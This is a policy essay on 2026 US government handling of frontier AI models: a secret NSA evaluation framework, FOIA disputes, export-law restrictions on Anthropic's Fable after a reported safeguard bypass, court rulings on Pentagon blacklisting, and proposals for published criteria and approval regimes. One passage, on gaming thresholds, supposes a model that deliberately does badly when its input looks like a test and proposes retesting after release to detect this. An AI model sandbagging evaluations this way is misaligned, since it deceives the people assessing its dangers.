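The government handed over 132 pages in mid-September. The AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, qualified his own headline with the words "Very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes a September agreement between the two sides. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which come to 60 pages. It did supply an index, which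 Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises:

- The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July.
- A draft executive order from May, also seven pages, is the only record the government cites on the legal authority for the programme.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming trusted partners that had clearance to use a model early.

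The messages are the best evidence so far that officials were approving early users. Earlier evidence came largely from anonymous sources and the companies' own accounts. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may withhold the messages.

Some of the government's grounds for withholding the framework look weak. It cites the FOIA exemption for national security, which covers only properly classified records, yet in August an official had called the framework unclassified. The government could have classified it later, because agencies can classify a document after somebody requests it if a senior official is personally involved. But it would then have classified rules it had already discussed with a room of technology companies. The government also cites the exemption for internal deliberations, which the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck*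 (1975) an agency cannot use to hide the rules it applies. It also relies on a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, which fits a company's report of a software flaw better than rules the government wrote itself.

The case for withholding the partner messages is stronger. The government says it derived the names from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence, and most companies would not want a rival to read theirs.

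### The case for secrecy

Officials have barely explained in public why parts of the evaluation should be secret. TechRadar reports only that the White House sees a legitimate need for secrecy, but there are good arguments for that view.

The best reason for secrecy concerns the test itself. Models learn from the internet, so once a test is public they may remember the answers. To measure whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws, the NSA therefore needs flaws that nobody has published, and some of those may be in software that hospitals and banks still use. Publishing the test would show attackers flaws they could exploit. It could also reveal which weaknesses the agency exploits in its own spying.

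Publishing test results can be dangerous too. If testers report that a model is poor at attacking browsers but excellent at attacking industrial controllers, a criminal would learn which model to use and what to attack. A report on a bypass that the developer has not yet fixed would be even more useful to the criminal.

Anyone who wants to steal a restricted model could use a list of trusted partners to choose a target. A foreign spy who cannot get into Anthropic's systems, for example, might try the least careful of a hundred organisations with access.

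Finally, people adjust their behaviour to any threshold they know about. French law places extra duties on companies with 50 or more employees, and the economists Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found unusually many companies with 49. If the government published the score above which it reviews a model, some developers would presumably aim just below it.

The first three arguments justify hiding test questions, unfixed weaknesses and perhaps partners' names, but not who makes a decision, how long it may take or what an organisation must do to become a partner. The argument about gaming also applies to the threshold. But a developer can reliably stay below a threshold on questions it has never seen only by building a model that is worse at hacking, or one that deliberately does badly whenever its input looks like a test. The government should welcome the less dangerous model, and it can look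 for deliberate failure by testing again after release.

The NSA already works under published rules in a similar area. When a US agency finds an unknown software flaw, officials must decide whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw for spying. The government long kept the procedure for this decision secret, and released a redacted version only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued. In November 2017 the White House published the procedure's charter. It names the agencies that take part, lists what they weigh, sets deadlines and requires an annual report, while the flaws and most individual decisions stay secret. Because the charter is public, critics can see and object to its exceptions, such as the one for flaws that the government acquires under a confidentiality agreement.

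### What secrecy has cost so far

The best-documented problem is that companies cannot plan, as OpenAI found during the 13 days between GPT-5.6's limited preview on 26 June and its public release on 9 July. The finished framework has not solved this for everyone. According to Nolan, even companies that work with open-weight models were unsure whether they could submit one, or what would happen if they did.

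Some companies know the rules and others do not, and this too is well documented. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework, and Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. It is less clear whether this has helped the large companies commercially. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models that seem to have the government's approval, but a company outside the framework avoids a month of review, which could help it catch up. No published sales or investment figures show which effect is larger.

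Congress has also had to work without the text. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse depends on legal protections for companies that share information about software flaws. These protections were due to expire on 30 September, and Protect Democracy complained that lawmakers were deciding whether to extend them without having seen the programme's terms.

No public evidence so far shows that a company gained or lost a place on a partner list because of its politics. The hostility to Anthropic in parts of the administration is reason to worry about favouritism, but outsiders would need the 28 withheld messages to look for a pattern. Withholding them also harms honest officials, because nobody can clear them of suspicion.

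Secrecy also makes people fear that errors will go uncorrected, and this fear is well founded. When testers publish their methods, other people find problems, as Epoch AI did when it compared the tests of Mythos Preview. The NSA's secret tests probably contain mistakes too, since nearly all tests do, but only the NSA and the people it consults can find them.

Protect Democracy contrasts the government's review with how OpenAI handled its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. About six weeks after the incident, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and outside evaluators it had invited published their own analysis the same day. Companies trying to prevent another such incident could use both documents, but they could not find out whether the government's review even tests for the problem.

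The weakest complaint, which Senate Democrats made in August, is that unclear American rules drive American companies to Chinese models. Chinese models are cheaper, which would explain the shift equally well.

### What a published standard could contain

For each part of the standard, officials could publish what a developer or a citizen needs to know and keep secret only what would help an attacker.

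| Part of the standard | Publish | Keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might attack what, and how a model would help | Intelligence about particular groups |
| Trigger for review | The kind of task, and how well a model must do | The tasks and their solutions |
| Decision | The responsible official and the deadline | The names of individual analysts |
| Consequences | What each result leads to | How a bypass works, until the developer fixes it |
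| Trusted partners | Who qualifies, with numbers admitted and refused | Customer lists, and names if a partner asks |
| Past decisions | A short summary of each one | Details that reveal an unfixed weakness |

The trigger is the hardest part to write, but published examples can help. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's safety rules, revised in April 2025, describes two levels of hacking ability in words. A model is "High" if, for example, it can automate whole cyberattacks against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one. The descriptions concern the danger itself, but a phrase like "reasonably well-defended" leaves a lot to OpenAI's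 own judgement.

Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American benchmark with the public criteria in the EU's AI Act. Under the act as passed in 2024, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission publishes a list of the models it designates. Any developer can apply this rule to its own model, but the rule measures the size of the training run rather than what the model can do. The best American rule would probably cover hacking ability, as OpenAI's standard does, and use the EU's procedure of notice, reply and a public list.

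Outsiders would still have to trust the hidden part of the test. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint assessors from the federally funded research centres that already do secret work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. Agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

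This would add a useful second opinion, but the centres would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already funds them. A laboratory that works for the Energy Department, such as Sandia or Livermore, could more easily tell the NSA that its benchmark is wrong. The assessors could avoid slowing every release by checking each new version of the benchmark once, instead of checking every model.

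### Who qualifies as a trusted partner

The same proposal would have NIST publish "function-based" criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. Organisations would qualify by the work they do rather than whom they know. EO 14409 already contains the beginnings of such a criterion. It says early access should strengthen critical infrastructure, and elsewhere mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

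A workable rule might require officials to admit every applicant that maintains software a great many people or essential services depend on, can repair the flaws it finds within, say, 30 days, will limit access to named employees and keep records of what they do, and is free of control by a hostile foreign government. Officials would give written reasons to anyone they refuse. If there is not enough computing power for all who qualify, they would rank applicants by the number of people who depend on their software.

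Such a rule would produce a different list from one based on size or connections. A community bank would often fail because it buys its software and could not repair a flaw in it, but the company that sells software to hundreds of such banks would pass. The volunteers who maintain a free program that runs on millions of servers might also pass. Protect Democracy notes that independent and open-source developers currently seem to have no way to become partners.

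The fourth condition would also have given officials a rule to cite in the spring, when they objected to Anthropic giving Mythos to a South Korean telecoms firm with suspected ties to China. They would still have had to decide how much evidence of such ties was enough.

Partners' names need not always be secret. Anthropic named some of the first companies to get Mythos Preview. A small water utility has better reason to stay anonymous, because being named could attract attackers it is less able to fight off. Officials could protect the utility by publishing only the number of partners in each industry and the number of applicants they refused. Outsiders could still see whether, for instance, one cloud company's customers were accepted unusually often.

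### A sample criterion, applied to Fable 5

A rule for hacking ability that leaves the test questions secret might read like this:

1. The rule covers public models that could let a moderately skilled attacker build working attacks on widely used software.
2. Testers give each submitted model at least 100 secret exploit-building tasks, with its safeguards off. The model needs review if it scores more than 10 percentage points above the best model the public can already use. This difference is its lead.
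3. Testers repeat the tasks on the version meant for the public, with safeguards on, using every bypass that anyone has reported.
4. If that version recovers less than half of the lead, the government does not restrict it. If it recovers half or more, the developer has seven days to fix the problem and must limit the model's security work in the meantime.
5. If the model fails a retest, the government may hold it back for 30 days, and may renew this only with written reasons.
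6. A named official outside the NSA decides within ten days of submission, or within three days of a report of a new bypass, and publishes a summary within 90 days.

The figures of 10 points and one half are choices, and officials who fear attacks more than delays would pick lower ones.

CAISI's published scores on ExploitBench show roughly how the rule would have worked in June. Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, 16.5 points more than GPT-5.5, which was already public and scored 40.7%. A model as strong as Mythos Preview would therefore have needed review. Fable would almost certainly have needed review too, because its underlying model was newer and did better than Mythos Preview on at least one other hacking test. Adding half of the lead, about 8 points, to GPT-5.5's score puts the line for the public version at 49%.

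Under this standard, when Amazon reported its bypass on the evening of Thursday 11 June, testers would have applied Amazon's method to the secret tasks and had until Sunday to produce a score. If Fable had scored 45%, it would have stayed online. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggests that Fable would have stayed online, but nobody has published the score that would confirm it.

If Fable had scored 55%, Anthropic would have had until about 21 June to fix the problem, while stricter filters sent most security work to an older model. Anthropic took until the end of June to get its new classifier approved and Fable back online. At that speed, Anthropic would have missed the deadline, and users would have lost Fable for about ten days instead of 18. With a known target and no argument over whether the problem was real, Anthropic might have finished in time.

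This rule would not have applied in either case to Mythos 5, which was not public. If officials were worried about who had it, they could have used the rules on trusted partners.

A hundred tasks would be just enough for this. If each task is an independent pass or fail, a bypass that adds nothing beyond GPT-5.5 would still score above 49% by luck about 5% of the time, and a bypass that unlocks everything would score below 49% about as often. With only 25 tasks, each error would happen about 20% of the time. Officials can publish the number of tasks and the likely error without revealing the questions.

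No criterion covers every danger, so officials would need an emergency clause that let them act at once against a threat this one had missed. They would have to give the developer written reasons within two days and tell the public as much as they safely could. People could then count the exceptions, and if officials used the clause for every model, everyone would know that they were not following the published criterion.

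The summary can be short. For GPT-5.6, it could have included the date officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch to about 20 customers, their reason (the model exceeded the threshold for exploit building), the number of hours testers then spent trying to get past its safeguards, and the result that led officials to end the request. Security researchers commonly give a manufacturer about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and the same delay would suit a summary that mentions a bypass.

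### Criteria that go out of date

Models improve so quickly that any fixed threshold may soon be useless. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task a model can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, if officials set a threshold at four times the length the best model could then complete, ordinary models would pass it in a little over nine months. The European threshold of 10²⁵ calculations has aged in this way, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models that exceeded it.

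The sample criterion avoids part of the problem because it compares each new model with the best one already public, so the threshold rises as public models improve. But if each new model scored 8 points above the last, none would need review, even though five releases would raise the best public score by 40 points. The rule therefore needs a second, fixed trigger, such as the first time any model takes over a simulated network with active defenders. That trigger would rarely apply, and officials would have to replace it once several public models had met it.

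Revising a threshold in public is tedious but possible. In the 1990s the Commerce Department published a speed above which computers needed a licence for export to countries such as China and Russia. Because ordinary computers kept reaching that speed, the government raised the limit for civilian buyers in several steps, from 7 billion operations a second in 1996 to 190 billion in early 2002. In 2006 it replaced the measure of speed itself, which had become a poor guide to what a machine could do. Exporters complained that each change came too late, but they always knew the current limit.

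Officials could plan for changes to the thresholds by setting each one to expire after six months. Before then, they would have to renew it or publish a new one, and a model already under review would keep the threshold that applied when its developer submitted it. The rest of the standard would need revising much less often. Deadlines, the duty to give reasons and the conditions for becoming a trusted partner do not depend on how capable current models are, so the speed of AI progress is no reason to keep them secret.

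## What would make a restriction defensible in law?

A published standard is of little use unless officials have a legal power to act on it. No US law gives them a power written for AI models, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or "technology" abroad. Technology includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as a hacking tool. Sharing such information with a foreigner inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Commerce imposed the June licence requirement by an "is informed" letter, without public rulemaking.

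### How well export law fits a model

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the legal framework for the June order plausible on its face. Its strength depends on exactly what Commerce meant to control.

Export law applies most readily to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. The Biden administration briefly put weights on the control list, and Trump rescinded that rule when he returned to office. But Fable's customers never receive its weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, possibly including people the company needed to fix the bypass.

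The law fits a model's outputs less well. If Fable wrote attack code for a user in another country, that code might count as information necessary for using a controlled hacking tool, but a translated letter or a recipe would not. To justify banning all foreign use because some outputs are dangerous, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not block those outputs, which the two sides dispute.

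A ban on all remote use is the most legally doubtful restriction. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use software running on American computers. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it, though legislatures sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

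Rozenshtein wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter, which relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses. Relying on that rule may help the government a little, because the 2018 Act also lets Commerce control what Americans do for foreign military intelligence services, whether or not anything crosses a border. But the order covered every foreign national, and very few of them work for such a service.

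### Why the usual review does not apply

People harmed by a federal agency's decision can normally challenge it under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. A judge can set the decision aside if it was "arbitrary" or "capricious", or if the agency skipped a required procedure. However, *Title 50* of the U.S. Code exempts export controls, with narrow exceptions, from the Act's rules on public comment and hearings and from its provisions for judicial review. The president must tell two congressional committees before amending the export regulations, but a letter to one company does not amend them.

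ACUS, a federal body that advises on procedure, traced the exemption to 1949 in its 1991 recommendation, *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings*. At that time, Congress regarded export controls as a temporary extension of wartime measures, closely tied to foreign policy. ACUS found that exporters often could not learn why Commerce had refused them a licence or predict what it would do next, and it recommended repealing the exemption. Congress kept the exemption when it rewrote the law in 2018.

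A company can still claim that an order violates the Constitution, or that officials went beyond what the Act allows. The second claim rarely succeeds. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company on a Commerce blacklist, because it had not shown a clear enough violation of the Act. So a court might let Commerce's reading of the law on remote use stand even if most lawyers think it is wrong.

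So a court could let an order stand even if officials could not defend it. The ordinary tests are still the best guide to whether an order is defensible, because Congress and the courts developed them for agencies that make technical decisions under uncertainty.

### The June letter under the ordinary tests

In 1981 federal regulators dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. They reasoned that carmakers would choose belts that drivers could easily detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court set that decision aside, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency has to address the important parts of a problem and give an explanation that fits its evidence.

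The June letter fails this test. It contained no specific evidence, its ban left the bypass open to Americans, and officials have not shown that they considered stricter filters instead. Kessler's later testimony about an evaluation would not fix this, because courts generally judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time.

Officials could have met the *State Farm* standard with two pages explaining which hacking abilities Amazon's method unlocked, why other public models could not match them, and why tighter filters would not be enough. A court applying that standard reviews whether the agency gave a reasoned explanation, not whether it was right, so the finding could have stood even if Anthropic's engineers disagreed with all of it.

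*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) deals with false reasons. The commerce secretary wanted to add a citizenship question to the census and said it would help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had made up his mind before his staff looked for another department to request the question. The Supreme Court found the explanation contrived and sent the decision back.

Anthropic would have had some evidence of pretext in June. The letter cited military-intelligence uses, while officials talked in public about a jailbreak and the company's attitude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated. But Amazon's warning came before the order, the government restricted OpenAI two weeks later, and it let Fable return after a technical fix, all of which count against pretext. The public evidence supports the charge of pretext much less than the charge that the government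 explained itself badly.

The test from *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) has the most legal force because it rests on the Constitution and so applies despite the exemption. Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, bought wind-farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the government should first have told Ralls its reasons, shown it the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to reply, though Ralls had no right to see classified evidence.

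Anthropic got a few phone calls and a letter without specifics. Amazon's report came from a private company, so at least that part of the evidence was probably unclassified, and officials could have sent it to Anthropic on Friday morning. The government has two replies. First, an emergency can excuse late notice, although nobody claimed on 12 June that an attack was under way. Second, Ralls had already bought its wind farms, whereas the Supreme Court has long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. The second reply is better, but it is less convincing because the order also made Anthropic lose its American customers.

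### Is releasing a model speech?

Some critics would challenge these restrictions as censorship. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, reports that Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, wants lawyers to look for cases showing that making, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. It also includes Preston Byrne's argument that the user of a language model is both speaker and listener, since the model only continues what the user has started. If they are right, blocking a release is a prior restraint, which American courts tolerate far less readily than punishment after the fact.

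The closest precedent also involved export control. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department said he needed an arms-export licence. A federal judge held that his source code was speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but never reheard it because the government relaxed its rules.

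In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, because programmers read source code to learn how something works, while nobody reads billions of weights. They expect courts to accept a rule that developers need approval before release, even if models are speech, as long as the procedure protects the developer. The Supreme Court set out these protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors. Within a short fixed time, a censor must either issue the licence or go to court. The June letter included neither a deadline for the government's decision nor a requirement that it go to court.

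Courts also distinguish what a program expresses from what it does. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld a ban on a website posting it because the ban was aimed at the unlocking. Officials were likewise worried about what Fable could do to other people's computers. That worry would justify a filter on hacking help more easily than an order that also stopped foreigners living in the United States from using Fable to write essays.

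If judges ruled that the government could not control how people use a model, Mowshowitz expects the government would instead stop companies from training strong models or keep people from getting access to them. Ball's answer to this problem is to regulate the companies rather than the models.

The free-speech argument would be strongest if officials made political content a condition of release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that they could do this in secret. A company has a simpler claim when it says officials punished it for its own public statements, because a judge then doesn't have to decide whether a model is speech. Anthropic has already won one case with this kind of claim.

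### Two rulings on the Pentagon's label

In March 2026 Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had to challenge the labels in separate courts and got opposite results.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government had labelled the company under a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. It first argued that Anthropic could alter or shut off Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not contest, that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it. The government then said instead that it could not trust the company, mainly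 because of what Anthropic had said in the press. Lin found that the government had retaliated unlawfully and should have given Anthropic notice first.

She applied both *State Farm* and the census case. The statute requires a written finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and a discussion of those measures for Congress. Hegseth had signed the required sentence, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered an alternative. Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time, wrote the four-page risk assessment one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome.

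Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but wrote that an empty invocation of national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate ...". The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agrees that the words "national security" should not end judicial review, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

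On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label, which came under a 2018 law on government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority thought the secretary should be the one to weigh the risks of a new technology, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains. In April the same three judges had refused to suspend the label, comparing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the prospect of judges managing military AI purchases during a war.

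The rulings differ most on urgency. Lin saw no emergency that could excuse the lack of notice. The appeals court held that the Pentagon could lawfully blacklist Anthropic at once on urgent security grounds, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own order, which allowed up to 180 days to remove the company's products. In August the same appeals court had told the Pentagon to give Hesai, a Chinese technology company, notice and the unclassified evidence before listing it as a Chinese military company. The two cases involve different laws, but it is odd for an American supplier to get less protection.

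Neither ruling has settled the matter. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label was still in place in mid-November while the case remained open.

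These cases are only a rough guide to release restrictions. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* proposes that judges defer when officials decide which tools the military should use, and apply more scrutiny when officials use a security power to penalise somebody. The June letter fits neither category, since it was a regulation that stopped a company from serving private customers and was not openly a punishment. A court would probably have deferred to officials on how dangerous Fable was, but been less tolerant of the letter's lack of reasons and notice.

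### Safeguards for a future power

Many people who object to the June letter still think the government needs a power to restrict models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days earlier, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Center for American Progress accepts a temporary power if officials must disclose its use and courts and Congress can undo it. Without disclosure, it points out, an administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and turn down the Democratic National Committee.

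The safeguards could work like this:

1. **Written findings.** Officials state the threat, the test result and the milder measures they rejected, with a reason for each. Lin's ruling shows why a standard sentence isn't enough. Where the evidence is secret, ACUS would have the commerce secretary read it personally and certify that it supports the decision, and would let the company's lawyers see as much as possible under a court-style secrecy order.
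2. **A time limit.** The order lapses after 14 days unless a judge extends it. Federal judges already work under this limit when they issue an emergency order without hearing the other side. The June letter would have run out on 26 June.
3. **Fast review.** The order takes effect at once, and the government must defend it within a week before a judge who can see secret evidence. Emergency wiretaps in spying cases work much like this, because the attorney general can approve one immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days. That court usually hears only the government and refuses very little, so the developer's lawyers, with security clearances, would have to be in the room.
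4. **Disclosure to Congress.** The relevant committees get the findings within days, including the classified part.

The time limit matters more than a congressional override. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress has been able to overturn an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. An override would therefore usually need two-thirds of both houses, whereas a time limit ends the order without a vote.

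Strict rules for orders would also tempt officials to make requests instead, as they did with GPT-5.6. Courts can sometimes review informal actions. Lin treated a social-media post by Hegseth as a reviewable decision because it told military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic "effective immediately". But a request to stagger a launch is much harder to challenge, because the company was formally free to refuse. The same duties to write down reasons, set an end date and tell Congress should apply whenever officials ask a developer to hold back a model.

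### Are courts too slow, and do judges know enough?

Anthropic's case in the appeals court took 200 days from filing to judgment, while the restriction on Fable lasted 18 days. At the pace UK AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking task that models can complete would have grown about 2.6-fold in those 200 days. Mark and Scher similarly worry that agency rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

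Courts can move much faster when they have to. Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures within a month of Anthropic's complaint. On 15 June 1971 the Nixon administration went to court to stop The New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The case passed through three levels of courts, and the Supreme Court ruled against the government on 30 June.

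Delay also does limited harm to the public if the order stays in force during the review, because most of the harm falls on the developer. Lifting an order by mistake is more dangerous. The government could come back with better evidence against a model like Fable, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so a judge should require more evidence before allowing its release.

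The objection about expertise has support in the Supreme Court. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the court warned judges against second-guessing decisions about security clearances. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in the census case, feared that looking for pretext would invite political opponents to allege bad faith every time. A judge could not have worked out how far Amazon's bypass went, but she could have asked whether anyone in the government had measured it and what they found.

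In the supply-chain case, the Pentagon misunderstood the technology, assuming in a memo that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during a battle. The mistake came to light because the company could put evidence before a judge. Anthropic could have corrected it in an afternoon if officials had asked first.

A federal judge would know less than a commission of specialists, but can rule against the president without losing the job. thezvi reports that in late June the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the heads of such commissions at will, except at the Federal Reserve.

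## Who should decide, and should approval be required?

People who agree that officials handled June 2026 badly still disagree about who should have the power to restrict a model, and about whether developers should need permission to release one at all.

### Approval before every release

Sexton's proposal for the think tank Third Way would make approval compulsory. An independent body would evaluate every new frontier model before launch, and the developer could not release a model that failed. The body would keep testing after release, defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, and any decision to block a model would have a time limit.

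His main argument is that a voluntary system depends on the goodwill of the companies it checks, since any of them can withdraw. He also denies that he would be giving the government a new veto over releases, saying "That is already the status quo." Some of the president's supporters also want compulsory tests. In May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures aligned with Trump's movement urged him to require them, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein.

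Sexton compares AI models to cars, medicines and nuclear technology, which he says the United States vets before they reach the public, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The regulator tests some of them afterwards and can order a recall. Medicines and nuclear technology show why people fear approval systems. Sexton cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorised no new reactors between 1978 and 2012, though high costs and weak demand explain much of that gap.

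Delays of even a year would make approval unworkable for AI. At the pace UK AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete grows almost sixfold in a year, so a model that spent a year in review would be obsolete by the time it was released. A 30-day limit would avoid this, but only if the agency had enough staff to meet it.

Compulsory approval might not have prevented the June recall. CAISI had apparently tested Fable 5 before the recall, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers rated the launch safeguards very highly, so CAISI would probably have approved the model. Amazon reported its bypass two days after the launch. An agency that approves models therefore also needs the power to act after release, which officials can abuse just as they can abuse export controls.

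### A temporary power to restrict

Other proposals would let developers release models without permission and have the government step in only when something looks seriously wrong. In Amodei's June version, a third party must assess the model first. The Center for American Progress's proposal relies on a time limit, disclosure and the courts.

This approach would not delay most models. If the law also made officials wait for an outside assessment, someone would have had to measure what Amazon's bypass unlocked before Commerce could send its letter.

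The Center for American Progress distrusts Trump, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to any president having sole power to restrict models. A president could, for example, block one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in.

The main danger is that temporary powers tend to last. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force more than 45 years later because every later president renewed it. A time limit on an AI restriction would do little if the official who imposed the restriction could also extend it, which is a good reason to have a judge decide on extensions.

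A careful new law for AI models would also do little to restrain officials if Congress left export law as it is, because a future commerce secretary in a hurry could still write another "is informed" letter. The Center for American Progress therefore wants its safeguards to apply whichever legal authority officials use. That requirement matters more than most other details of such a law.

### Testing without a veto

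UK AISI tests models but cannot block them. A company has less reason to hide a weakness from testers who cannot punish it, and its engineers can help the testers get the best performance out of the model. The testers can also gain influence through the rest of government. Transformer reports that UK AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and gives its findings to regulators that do have legal powers.

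Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in June that America's voluntary review gives AI companies a "free pass at the expense of Americans' safety and security", according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Given the government's orders and requests that month, it is hard to say the companies got a free pass. But she is right that a developer can refuse to take part, as Anthropic showed when it released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI.

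The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, cannot order anyone to change anything, but the transportation secretary must answer each of its recommendations in writing within 90 days. Under a similar rule with a deadline of a few days, Commerce could not have ignored CAISI's findings so easily in June. The rule would not help if a company refused to be tested, so Congress could make testing compulsory while leaving the results advisory. Testing would take developers some time, but nobody could use a result to keep a model off the market.

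### No approval power

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that any agency with the power to approve models would probably serve the industry's interests, punish companies the administration disliked and leave everyone unsure of the law. It thinks retaliation is especially likely with AI because people use models to express themselves.

Opponents of approval also fear that it would protect the largest companies. If a review cost $20 million, that would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million. There is some evidence of this effect from another field. The economists Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology vendors and Google gained share from smaller competitors. The worry is weaker at the frontier, where few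 companies can afford to train a model anyway, and stronger for developers just behind it, particularly if the rules spread to them.

Cato dislikes the idea of an FDA for AI, but it calls the present informal process "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". A formal agency must decide on technical grounds, give public reasons, hear appeals and stay within limits set by Congress. Officials did none of this in June. Neil Chilson had made much the same argument in the spring.

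This claim is persuasive about fairness and predictability, but less clearly so about speed. The informal system delayed GPT-5.6 by 13 days and removed Fable for 18 days, whereas a formal one might delay every model by a month. Someone who cares mainly about speed could reasonably prefer occasional bad decisions to a delay for every model.

Cato wants Congress to set up a process that covers only significant risks and puts clear limits on regulators. Its position is closer to the Center for American Progress's than one would expect from a libertarian group, though Cato is warier of giving anyone the power to hold models back.

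A stricter version, in which the government could never stop a release, would leave victims to sue after the harm was done. A small developer could not pay the damages from a series of attacks on hospitals, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Congress would also have to take away the power that Commerce claimed under export law, because refusing to create a new approval system would still let officials do what they did in June.

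### Rules for companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the large companies that build frontier models instead of the models. The law would cover a company once, for example, its yearly spending on AI research passed a certain amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms build such models. Banks and insurers already work under similar rules, because their products also change faster than a regulator can define them.

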